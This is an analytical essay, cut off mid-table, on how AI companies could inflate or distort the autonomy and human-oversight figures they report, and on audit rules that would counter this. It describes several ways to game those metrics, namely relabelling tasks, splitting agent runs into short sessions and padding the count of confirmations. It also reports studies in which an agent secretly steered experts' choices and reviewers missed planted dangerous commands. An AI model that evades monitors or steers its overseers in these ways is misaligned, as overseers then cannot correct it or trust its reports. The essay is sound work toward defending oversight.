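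The provider decides this itself, as a New York employer does. But under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, the provider has to write down its reasoning before it sells the system, register the system in a public database and show the documents to authorities on request. Authorities can overrule the classification, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the rules. A system that profiles individual people is always high-risk, whatever the provider argues. An AI company could do the equivalent for autonomy labels by keeping a list of the tasks it put just below a reporting threshold, with a reason for each.

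### Trying out the defences

Freezing the task list stops the company from lowering its AI-led share by merging an agent's experiments with the human planning that came before them and grading the whole as collaboration. Epoch AI split tasks wherever it thought the parts might be automated at very different times, and more finely where the work calls for research taste, but acknowledged that others could divide the work differently. But a frozen list makes no difference in the example of the 80 tasks, because the same 1,000 tasks are on it before and after.

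The list becomes useful if the company also fixes some answers in advance. Before any threshold exists, it could set aside 50 graded tasks, including plenty of borderline ones, and require every later version of the grader to reproduce their labels. The reworded prompt would then fail on the tasks that resemble the training-run job. Any fixed list goes out of date, however. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%. By spring, a task list from October would have badly misrepresented the mix of work. The company could handle this by publishing figures for the old and new lists side by side for a few months.

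Outside raters would grade tasks without knowing the company's labels or which month the tasks came from. Suppose they grade all 1,000 tasks with the original prompt and, like Claude and Anthropic's staff, match the company's labels 59% of the time, leaving 410 disagreements. If honest disagreements are as likely to be above the company's label as below it, chance will rarely produce a surplus of more than about 40 in either direction. The relabelling adds a surplus of roughly 80 tasks that the outsiders rate higher, so the comparison would reveal it. With a sample of 200 tasks, chance alone could produce a surplus of 18 and the relabelling would add only 16, so the comparison could easily miss it.

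So a small outside check of labels this noisy is of little use, and a large one requires a company to show outsiders a great deal of confidential work. METR, which worked under Anthropic's redaction rights in October, listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Raters of labels might need to reveal even less, because they could publish counts of agreements and disagreements without describing any task. According to Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, outside verification of Anthropic's index would need a common methodology and a check of the judge model by a third party or by another company's models. Another company's model can grade 1,000 tasks as easily as 200.

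Whoever does the rating has to work from the original prompt. If the company gives raters its new sentence about choosing between proposals, honest raters will apply it and confirm the 18%. New York's independent audits have a similar weakness, since they happen only after an employer has decided that the law applies to it.

Publishing the full distribution takes almost no effort. In the example, readers would see AL4 lose 80 tasks, AL3 gain 80 and no other level change, which should at least lead them to question the line between the two. But the table would look the same if the company's engineers had really taken back decisions in 80 tasks, so readers couldn't tell whether the work or the labelling had changed. Using "AL3 or above" as the headline would avoid the problem at this line, but that share is already over 90% at Anthropic and has little room to rise. It would also have its own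 borderline cases, between AL2 and AL3. It would be better to add a range. The invented company could report that AI leads between 18% and 26% of its work, depending on whether choosing between an agent's proposals counts as making a decision.

Tying labels to logged events would do the most to remove the judgement. The company could record whether the person or the agent came up with each step of a task, and call the task AI-led when the agent originated at least 80% of the steps. In the training-run job, the agent thought of the causes, the experiment and the fix, and the engineer changed one setting. If the steps are small enough for that change to be one among many, the job counts as AI-led regardless of the prompt's wording about "calls", and the 80 tasks would stay at AL4.

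Anthropic's decision classifier already comes close to this, but its results leave room for discretion. Suppose a task has ten planning decisions and forty execution decisions. If the person and Claude divide them as in the average Claude Code session, the person makes seven of the planning decisions and eight of the execution decisions, or 70% of the planning but only 30% of all decisions. A company could describe this task as led by a person or by an agent, depending on which decisions it counted, so it would have to publish both shares.

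Simple counts from the log are a useful cross-check, because no grader has to interpret them. Anthropic found that Claude takes about eight actions per prompt when the user makes most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude makes most of the planning decisions. If the 80 relabelled tasks averaged 16 actions per prompt, an auditor could reasonably ask why the company calls them collaboration. The company might have a good answer, because expert users also set off longer chains of actions than novices, 12 against five, and experts often direct the agent most precisely.

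The result of any rule based on steps also depends on how the work is divided into tasks. If the company split the training-run job into a diagnosis, an experiment and a repair, each part would begin with an instruction from the engineer. The human share of the steps would go up, even though the engineer had made no new decisions.

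## Splitting long runs into short sessions

Dividing work differently also changes figures that don't require judging who led it, such as how long a turn lasts. Someone still has to decide what starts and ends a turn. If an agent that used to work for eight hours without a break now stops briefly every half hour, each turn is a sixteenth as long, even if nobody does anything useful during the stops.

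### What starts and stops the clock

Anthropic times a Claude Code turn until the agent stops or the user interrupts it, but other companies measure turns differently. Zed's *Agent Metrics*, from the maker of the Zed code editor, times a turn from the start of a request to the end of the response. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an outside study of Claude Code, uses telemetry, the usage data that the program sends out automatically. It starts a turn in the first minute of agent activity after the user does something, and ends it just before the user's next activity. Jellyfish can't distinguish an interruption from a user adding context, so either one ends the turn.

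Jellyfish also distinguishes *wall minutes*, which include idle gaps, from *active minutes*, when the agent's program showed some sign of activity. The distinction matters most for the longest runs. One agent in the data ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process, and another woke every ten minutes to check something and never produced output. A company could truthfully report runs like these as either hours or a few minutes of autonomous operation.

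With these definitions, Jellyfish found that the 99.9th percentile turn on one model, Claude Opus 4.6, lasted between 70 and 100 minutes of wall-clock time in spring 2026, roughly twice Anthropic's figure for January. The difference is weak evidence about autonomy, because the two figures come from different users, months and models, and from different ways of measuring time.

The definition of "session" also varies. Jellyfish defines a session as one continuous run of the Claude Code program, so restarting the program begins a new one. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes a service that hosts agents for customers, defines a session as the log of everything that happened. Anthropic stores the log separately from the software that drives the agent, so if that software crashes, a new copy reads the log and continues from the last event. An agent that restarts three times has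 worked in four sessions by Jellyfish's definition and one by Anthropic's.

Any per-session figure has this problem. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The rising success rate suggests that the agent needed less help. But the average would also have fallen to 3.3 if staff had split the same work, with the same interventions, into about 1.6 times as many sessions.

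Even with a fixed definition, faster models and subagents would shorten turns, which is partly why Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy. Anthropic also can't measure turn length for other companies' agents on its API.

### How one run becomes many records

Some products pause the agent at intervals and ask whether it should continue. According to a forum answer on coderapp, the agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor stops by default after 25 requests, and a user can raise the limit to 250. Such limits usually exist to keep an agent stuck in a loop from running up a bill. But each pause ends a turn, and each "yes" can count as a human intervention, so a lower limit can make the agent look more closely supervised.

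Most of Claude Code's own stops have more content than that. Anthropic had Claude classify them and found that Claude Code offered the user a choice between approaches in 35%, gathered diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and asked for approval or confirmation before an action in 11%. If a company published this breakdown regularly, a new interval prompt would show up as a jump in the share of plain confirmations.

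Scheduled restarts come from a limit on how much text a model can take in at once, its *context window*, which a long job can fill. According to an Anthropic engineering post, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached this limit. Summarising the earlier conversation didn't fix the problem, so Anthropic cleared the window entirely and started a fresh agent with a handoff note on the state of the work and the next steps. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, no longer had the habit, and the resets were "dead weight". Depending on how a company keeps its logs, each reset can start a new record even though no person was involved. Because a newer model may not need the resets, an auditor could fairly ask a company that still restarts its agents every half hour whether its current model does.

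Agents can also pass work from one session to the next through saved files. They need some such record because, as Anthropic explains in a passage quoted by VentureBeat, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". AI Engineer (2026) describes a method, presented by Anthropic staff at a conference, in which the first session turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a list of features, a progress file and a code repository. Each later session reads the progress file and continues the work. The software engineer Addy Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a programmer can build a working version of this setup in an evening with a short script and one data file. In the logs, a week of such work looks like dozens of unrelated short sessions. The script may also start each session with a message in the user's turn, so the logs can record a human prompt that no human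 wrote.

Finally, one agent can start several subagents, each with its own record. This gets the work done sooner if the parts don't overlap. Suppose sixteen subagents finish an eight-hour job in half an hour. The shorter time matters for judging how quickly a person would have to react to a mistake. But the agents still did eight hours of work on one instruction, and a list of sixteen half-hour turns hides that.

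### Ten thousand turns

Suppose a product logs 10,000 turns in a week, of which 9,980 last one minute and 20 last 480 minutes. Agents work for 19,580 minutes in total, and 49% of that time (9,600 minutes) falls in turns longer than an hour. The 20 long turns are 0.2% of all turns, so the 99.9th percentile of turn length is 480 minutes.

The company then adds a "continue?" prompt every 30 minutes, and users always answer yes, so each long turn becomes 16 turns of 30 minutes. The table also shows what happens if the company adds the prompt to only ten of the long turns.

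| Statistic | Before | Ten long turns split | All twenty split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 10,000 | 10,150 | 10,300 |
| Median turn | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 99.9th percentile turn | 480 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total agent time | 19,580 minutes | 19,580 minutes | 19,580 minutes |
| Share of agent time in turns over an hour | 49% | 25% | 0% |

Splitting half of the long turns is enough to bring the percentile down to 30 minutes, because the remaining ten make up just under one in a thousand of the new total. Eight-hour turns still account for a quarter of all agent time. The time-weighted share falls more slowly, but it reaches zero once the company splits every long turn.

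The company could also lower the percentile without changing any of the long turns. If it started logging subagents separately and added 10,001 one-minute records, the 20 long turns would be less than a thousandth of the total, and the 99.9th percentile would be one minute. An influx of new users with quick questions would have the same effect, which is one reason to distrust a percentile even when nobody is gaming it.

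### How American law answered split deposits

Some bank customers in the United States have long split up cash deposits to avoid having them reported to the government. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Someone with $50,000 in drug money could deposit it in six parts, each below the limit, without triggering a report.

For a while, some customers avoided punishment this way. In its report *Money Laundering Crimes Act of 1986*, the Senate Judiciary Committee complained that prosecutors in some jurisdictions couldn't charge customers who split transactions on purpose. A witness at its hearings cited three recent decisions in which federal courts had refused to apply the Bank Secrecy Act's penalties.

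The government responded in two ways. It told banks to add the pieces together, and it made the splitting itself a crime.

The adding-up rule is now in *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* of the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. A bank must treat several cash transactions as one, regardless of why the customer made them separately, if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. Its domestic branches count as one bank, and money deposited over a weekend counts as received on the next business day.

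When the Treasury wrote this rule into its regulations in 1987, banks worried that they would have to buy new computers to find the matching transactions. According to FINRA's *Treasury Department Adopts Changes to the Requirements Concerning Financial Recordkeeping and Reporting*, a notice to American securities firms, the Treasury required them only to use what their existing systems could show. But if a bank suspected a customer of splitting transactions and avoided asking, the Treasury treated it as if it knew.

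A daily total doesn't catch a customer who deposits $9,900 every day for a week, but the criminal ban on splitting transactions to avoid a report, which Congress passed in October 1986, covers that case. According to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance for American bank examiners, the offence can involve any amount, one or more banks and one or more days, if the purpose is to avoid the report. The Department of Justice (2018) told Congress that the ban exists because splitting deprives investigators of valuable information about the use of the financial system.

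It is harder to prove why a customer split a deposit than to add up the total. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to show that a defendant knew splitting was illegal. Courts had to dismiss many pending cases, according to the Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, and Congress removed the requirement later that year. Prosecutors still have to show that the defendant intended to avoid the report. Sometimes the intention is obvious. In a case described by FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, a man gave a teller two stacks of $10,000 and took $100 off each when the teller began to fill in the form. A court convicted him. More often the pattern is ambiguous, and FFIEC warns examiners not to assume that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday is trying to avoid the report.

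The $10,000 limit may soon change. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in September that the department may raise the reporting thresholds. Splitters would then have a higher limit to stay under, but the adding-up rule would work as before.

### Joining the pieces

Autonomy figures need the adding-up rule more than the ban, at least to begin with. A 30-minute turn may come from a context reset, a spending limit or a wish to look better, and an auditor can rarely tell which. But the auditor doesn't need to know the motive to put the pieces back together. A joining rule could work like this:

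1. List every record of agent work, including subagents, with its start and end, its goal, and the saved files or memory that it read and wrote.
2. Link two records if they serve the same goal, or if the later one starts from state that the earlier one saved. Link every subagent to the agent that started it.
3. Cut the link if a human input between the two records added information. "Continue" adds none, while "use the March data instead" does.
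4. Cut the link if more than 12 hours passed between the two records without any agent working on the job.
5. Treat each chain of linked records as one *unattended stretch*. Add up the working time of all the agents in it and leave out the idle gaps.
6. Publish the share of all agent time that falls in stretches of more than an hour, and the number of agent-hours per substantive human input.

The 12-hour limit in step 4 is a compromise. If the limit were ten minutes, a company could escape the rule by making its agent wait eleven minutes between segments. The fifteen waits would add less than three hours to the eight-hour job above. With a 12-hour limit, they would add more than a week, and few customers would accept that. A much longer limit would cause a different problem, because a small job that runs once every night would be counted as one stretch that never ends.

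In the example, the users' replies only said yes, so the rule joins the 320 half-hour turns into 20 stretches of 480 minutes. The share of agent time in stretches over an hour returns to 49%, and the 99.9th percentile, now counted over stretches, returns to 480 minutes. Using sixteen parallel subagents in place of the prompts would give the same result, because step 5 adds up agent time, not elapsed time. The company should publish elapsed time as well, for readers who care how much time a person had to intervene.

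Real supervision does change the result. Suppose the user sent a correction halfway through five of the 20 long stretches. Those five become ten stretches of 240 minutes. They are still over an hour, so the share stays at 49%, but agent-hours per substantive input in the long work fall from 8 (160 hours and 20 instructions) to 6.4 (160 hours and 25 inputs). If the company had counted every "yes" as an input, it would have reported half an hour per input.

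The same ratio is nearly useless when calculated across all the work. If each of the 10,000 original turns began with one instruction, the agents worked for just under two minutes per input on average, and the 300 extra replies barely change that average. The company would therefore have to report the ratio separately for stretches over an hour.

Agent-hours also shrink when a model gets faster, but the number of actions stays the same, so it is useful to report both. Anthropic found that a prompt in Claude Code sets off about ten actions on average, but that in about one session in 2,300 the average is above 500. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) recommends that teams track actions per human instruction along with the mean time between interventions. A "continue?" prompt distorts actions per instruction as easily as it distorts measurements of time, so the company would need to apply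 step 3 here too.

### Where the joining rule goes wrong

Shared memory can cause the rule to join unrelated work. Suppose a company schedules two jobs for the same night, one to look for outdated software packages and one to summarise customer emails. Both agents read and add to a memory file that holds the company's style rules and notes from earlier jobs. The rule joins the two jobs because the second starts from state that the first saved, with no human input in between. This happens less when people are at the keyboard, because a new instruction breaks the link. The company could count only task files, such as a progress list, and ignore general memory, but then anyone who wanted to split a run could keep the progress list in general memory.

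Goals are just as hard to define. Osmani describes systems in which a manager agent takes issues from a tracker, hands them to other agents, checks the results and calls a person only when something goes wrong. If such a system resolves 300 issues in ten minutes each, the work could count as 300 short goals or as one 50-hour goal, clearing the backlog. Counting each issue as a goal seems more natural, but it rewards a company for writing smaller issues. Reporting both figures would at least show how much the result depends on the choice.

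Even a correctly joined stretch can mislead. An agent that spends one minute on a status check every ten minutes accumulates 144 minutes of work a day, which the rule correctly counts as long unattended work, since nobody is directing the agent. Anthropic had Claude rate agents' actions on scales from 1 to 10, and automatic health checks of this kind scored 8.0 for autonomy but 1.1 for risk. A company with thousands of such agents should list them separately so they don't obscure the few that rewrite its software overnight.

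The rule also requires records that the company may not have. When a customer builds an agent on Anthropic's API, the progress files, the script that restarts the agent, and any later human review are on the customer's side, so Anthropic sees only separate requests. The same problem arises in cash reporting. Someone asked FinCEN about a customer who gave $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of the same money-transfer company on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other payment, so only the parent company could add them up.

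How well an AI company can link sessions depends on the product. In Claude Code and in hosted services such as Managed Agents, Anthropic can follow work from start to finish. For the API, it could invite customers to attach a run number to each request, but customers with a reason to split their runs would be unlikely to provide one. The Treasury's compromise of 1987 would carry over fairly well. A company would have to combine any sessions its existing systems can link, and if it deleted the identifiers to avoid doing so, a regulator would treat it as though it had kept them.

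Step 3 is the hardest to carry out because a person or a model has to read what people wrote to their agents. Anthropic's researchers can't read the conversations for privacy reasons, so Claude classifies them and the researchers see only aggregates. When Anthropic checked these classifications on data it could examine, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Under the joining rule, each such mistake would separate sessions that should have been joined, making long stretches look shorter than they were. Anthropic's system also drops groups of activity that come from too few customers, so if the 20 long runs in the example all came from three customers, they could be left out of the published figures.

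## Counting nominal confirmations as human oversight

One of the few public figures on how often people oversee agents comes from the classifier that sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. For its February 2026 study, Anthropic applied the classifier to a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

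The 73% figure counts actions that show some sign of human involvement. It doesn't measure whether the person looked at the action, understood it or could have stopped it in time. A *nominal confirmation*, an approval someone gives without really examining the action, therefore counts as much as a careful one.

Anthropic treats both figures as upper bounds, because many transcripts contain text from people who aren't directing the agent, such as a message the agent is moderating. But the figures can also miss real oversight if a customer's staff check the work later.

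Human involvement also appeared to fall with task complexity, from 87% of tool calls on minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on high-complexity ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. The classifier tends to overestimate human involvement, yet it found none in a third of the high-complexity calls.

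### More confirmations, same oversight

Suppose again that a regulator rewards a high share of human-confirmed actions. A company can raise its share by letting a single click cover many actions. For example, an engineer approves an agent's plan to move a database, and the agent then takes 200 actions. The company can report one confirmation for 200 actions, or that a person approved all 200, since each was part of the plan. Even if the engineer read the plan closely, they approved it before anyone could know what would go wrong at action 140.

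A company can also raise the share of actions that humans confirm by asking them to approve harmless ones. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, of which 1,000 are harmless file reads that need no approval, and staff confirm 600 of the rest. The confirmed share is 30%. If the company adds a prompt to every file read, staff answer 1,600 prompts instead of 600 and the share rises to 80%, but the same 400 consequential actions still go ahead without confirmation.

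A company could also count approval by another AI as review. An AI reviewer may be a good check, but "reviewed" would no longer mean that a person looked at the work. Reviews that involve both people and AIs are harder to classify. Pistillo and colleagues point out that staff at AI companies usually see agents' work only after other agents have filtered it. Someone who signs off on an AI's summary of a transcript has reviewed only the summary, but the company may record a human review of the transcript.

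Finally, a company can name a person as responsible without consulting them. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, distinguishes work that takes effect only after a developer signs off from work that goes ahead unless a developer vetoes it. An engineer's name on a form doesn't show which kind of work it was. Even if the engineer never opens the notification, the company can report a responsible human for every release. The developers were more willing to let AI make decisions on mentally demanding tasks, so optional vetoes may be most common where missing one does the most harm. They were less willing to let AI act for them on tasks for which they felt accountable, which suggests that naming someone can help if that person expects to answer for the result.

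### What people do when an agent asks

Nominal confirmations also build up when nobody is trying to improve a figure. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code's frequent prompts lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, gives the approval rate as 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, gives it as 97%.

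A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97%. Telling careless users from attentive ones requires knowing which commands were dangerous. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

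According to the vendor blog Hyrax, 143 testers, or 13.6%, caught the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Paid testers may have less to lose than programmers working on their own files, so ordinary users might do better. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and subtler faults would be harder to spot.

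People are more critical of larger pieces of work. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) covers 567 *pull requests*, proposed changes to a shared codebase, that developers created with Claude Code for 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, about 45% of those after further changes. These figures come from different people and periods, but they suggest that users apply most of their judgment to plans and finished work and little to single steps.

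Many agent-written changes also enter codebases without a second person's review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* found that 45.5% of 268 merged agent pull requests had a human reviewer in the month to mid-August 2026. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* put the share at 55.7% of 230 in the month to early June. Both samples are tiny compared with the 225.8 million public commits (saved code changes) and pull requests that Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes to agents. Amplifying counts only human reviewers other than the author, so its figures leave out a developer who studies every line of a change under their own name but include a colleague who clicks "approve" without reading.

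More reviewers don't necessarily mean stricter review. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports a study in which people merged 81.2% of agent pull requests with a single reviewer and 80.3% of those with several people involved. Single reviewers mostly handled new features and groups mostly handled fixes, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, and the study didn't track how the code held up after merging.

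### How well people judge an AI's proposals

A reviewer who reads everything can still agree with the agent for poor reasons. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their agent had secretly favored. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026), asked 50 specialists in causal inference to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, with Claude Code as their assistant. The specialists had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They then had to recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

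For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor, which participants didn't know. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent's hidden instructions told it to stay honest and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. If the agent had had no influence, participants would have chosen its option about half the time. They chose it 86% of the time, so an option was 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the other one. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

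The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The agent's preference about the recommendation moved it by 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

The participants' own accounts revealed little of this. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A company that surveyed its reviewers could therefore honestly report that most of them said they made up their own minds, even if the AI had influenced them.

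Following the agent in this trial was reasonable, since both options were defensible and the help improved the analysis in other ways. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it. Participants were probably right to trust the agent with the code. But a log that recorded five human decisions per participant would have greatly overstated how much of the analysis came from people. Using senior staff wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect.

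AI advice also seems to make people less willing to admit doubt. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 314 people answered difficult questions about films and could decline to answer. They declined 36% of the time without AI and almost never with access to AI advice. In a follow-up with 812 people, small payments for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones didn't significantly change this. Film trivia is very different from code review, but reviewers also need to be willing to admit when they can't tell whether a change is safe.

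Automated aids can even worsen experts' performance. According to The Transmitter, the six most skilled of 50 mammography readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection, though six people are too few to settle much. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automation also wears down the skills overseers need. If they are right, a company would have to measure its reviewers' performance repeatedly, not just once.

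### Token involvement in European law

European regulators faced the problem of nominal confirmation before AI agents existed. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent. The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, since a bank could let software reject loan applicants and have an employee click "confirm" each time.

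In guidance revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR "by fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person overseeing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also told companies to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

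In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to credit scoring in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA declined to reveal how it weighted the data behind the score, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it.

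These rules protect people affected by decisions, so they wouldn't apply to most of a coding agent's tool calls. Still, the SCHUFA judgment suggests a useful test for autonomy figures, which is how far the outcome depends on the machine's output, whoever formally decides. The court set no percentage for "strongly", though, and even careful reviewers will accept nearly all the proposals of an agent that is nearly always right. A published figure therefore needs some measure of how much oversight the approvals provide.

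### Measuring what a confirmation is worth

The simplest candidate is the *override rate*, the share of proposals that people reject or change, but it is hard to interpret on its own. In the farming trial, participants departed from the agent's preference 14% of the time, which might look like healthy independence to a reader who didn't know that 50% would have meant the agent had no influence. A company could also raise the rate by having its agent propose needless steps for people to reject, or by counting a renamed variable as a change.

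Review time is better at exposing bad reviews than at confirming good ones. Someone who approves a 400-line change in eight seconds didn't read it, but taking ten minutes doesn't prove that they did, because they may have been doing something else. A company could also raise its average review time by disabling the "approve" button for 20 seconds. The share of approvals made too quickly for anyone to have read the material would be more informative than the average, although the same delay would keep some of those approvals from being counted.

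A company can also log how often reviewers opened the evidence, such as the changed files and test results, before approving. This figure is harder to inflate by accident, but an interface that opens every file automatically would bring it to 100%. Auditors should count only files that the reviewer chose to open, and count views of an AI's summary separately.

The most direct measure is a *seeded-error test*, in which someone plants faults in the work under review and counts how many the reviewers catch. Pistillo and colleagues give two American precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images to see how often they notice, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known but withheld from them, alongside real patients' samples.

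Anthropic's test with the dangerous commands was of this kind, but its subjects were users of a product. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues found no public test of the company staff who review what AI monitors flag. Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

A worked example shows what such a test adds. A company reports that people confirm 95% of its agents' actions. An auditor plants 100 faults among those actions, and the reviewers catch 12. The effective coverage is

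95% × 12% = 11.4%

People would therefore stop about 11% of faults, if faults are as common among confirmed actions as among unconfirmed ones. Confirming every action would raise that share by only 0.6 percentage points, whereas doubling the catch rate would raise it to 22.8%. The estimate is rough, because with only 100 planted faults the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%. If half of all faults were in the 5% of actions that nobody confirmed, the share stopped would fall to 6%.

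Pistillo and colleagues propose a measure that avoids this last assumption. A tester would plant flaws across all agent activity, including the parts that people never see, and report the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Because that share reflects the monitors and reviewers together, a company should publish the human catch rate separately. Otherwise, good monitors could hide the fact that reviewers catch nothing.

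A company that runs its own test can make it easy by planting crude faults, announcing the test week, or giving the work to its best reviewers. It can also plant all the faults in the first ten minutes of a session, which would probably inflate the result. In Anthropic's test, the catch rate early in a session was more than three times the rate after 50 prompts. Bad results can also go missing. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office urged the airport screeners' agency to ensure that its testing data were complete.

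An outsider should choose which faults to plant, ideally modelling them on real incidents, and spread them at random over reviewers and times of day. Even then, reviewers who suspect a test tend to behave differently, so the result probably overstates how much they catch on an ordinary day. The company also needs a way to remove any planted fault that a reviewer approves, so that a test backdoor doesn't end up in a finished product.

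### The case against approving every step

If reviewers catch so little, the response could be either to demand better reviews or to stop relying on step-by-step approval. Anthropic argues for the second. It wrote in February that rules requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", citing as evidence that experienced Claude Code users shift from approving actions to interrupting. It thinks regulators should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively.

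In the August test, the testers caught 14% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%, which greatly strengthens the argument. In August Anthropic also made the classifier, called auto mode, the default on several Claude Code plans. Such a switch lowers the share of actions that people confirm but blocks far more dangerous commands, so a regulator who rewarded a high share would discourage the safer design. Keeping the human prompts as well would help little, since the two together would catch about 90.5% if people and the classifier made mistakes independently.

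Fewer confirmations could also make human review better. In the worked example, reviewers confirmed 95% of actions and stopped 11.4% of the faults. The company could instead ask about only the riskiest tenth of actions. If that tenth contained half the faults and less tired reviewers caught 60% of them, they would stop 30% of all faults with about a tenth of the confirmations. The figures are invented, but the fall in the testers' catch rate after 50 prompts suggests that a lighter load could help.

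Anthropic, however, has a commercial interest in longer unattended work, and it reports that business users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. The interruption figures come overwhelmingly from software engineering, where people can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic accepts that the shift towards monitoring may be slower in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. A high interruption rate also doesn't show that people interrupt at the right moments. Showing that would take a seeded-error test of users who monitor agents without approving each step.

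The classifier isn't enough on its own either, because it missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands and an AI monitor may share blind spots with the agent it checks. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to list the decisions that only people may make, such as approving a large training run, and to test whether those people reject flawed proposals.

Anthropic objects to compulsory approval of *every* action, while Pistillo and colleagues want human approval for a few consequential ones, so the two positions are closer than they look. In Anthropic's API sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need about eight confirmations, few enough for a person to read properly. The company would still decide what counts as irreversible, so an auditor would have to sample the other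 992 actions to check its classification.

Oversight by monitoring needs its own figures, and the most useful is probably how long people take to stop an agent that goes wrong. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run until 2.5 hours after that, so the agent could have kept working for hours after human review began.

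Pistillo and colleagues suggest adding up the time from action to flag, from flag to review and from review to fix. The total would also show when reviewers can't keep up. At Anthropic's rate of about 50 human reviews a week, 5,000 flags from one incident would take nearly two years to clear, unless staff worked much faster in an emergency. A company could shorten the total by letting AI agents close most of the flags, so it should report AI-closed flags separately from the ones people resolved.

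## Choosing what the figure covers

A company's reported time to stop its agents depends on which agents it counts. If reviewers watch the main platform closely and a smaller one hardly at all, a response time for the main platform will be accurate but will make the company's oversight look better than it is. The company can change the figure without changing any definition, either by changing the figure's scope or by letting its agents' work move outside that scope.

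Suppose a company sells a coding agent with two modes. In *interactive* mode, a person at the keyboard can approve or interrupt the agent's actions. In *background* mode, a schedule or another program starts the agent, and nobody is there to approve anything. The company counts a session as fully automatic if the agent never had to ask for approval.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
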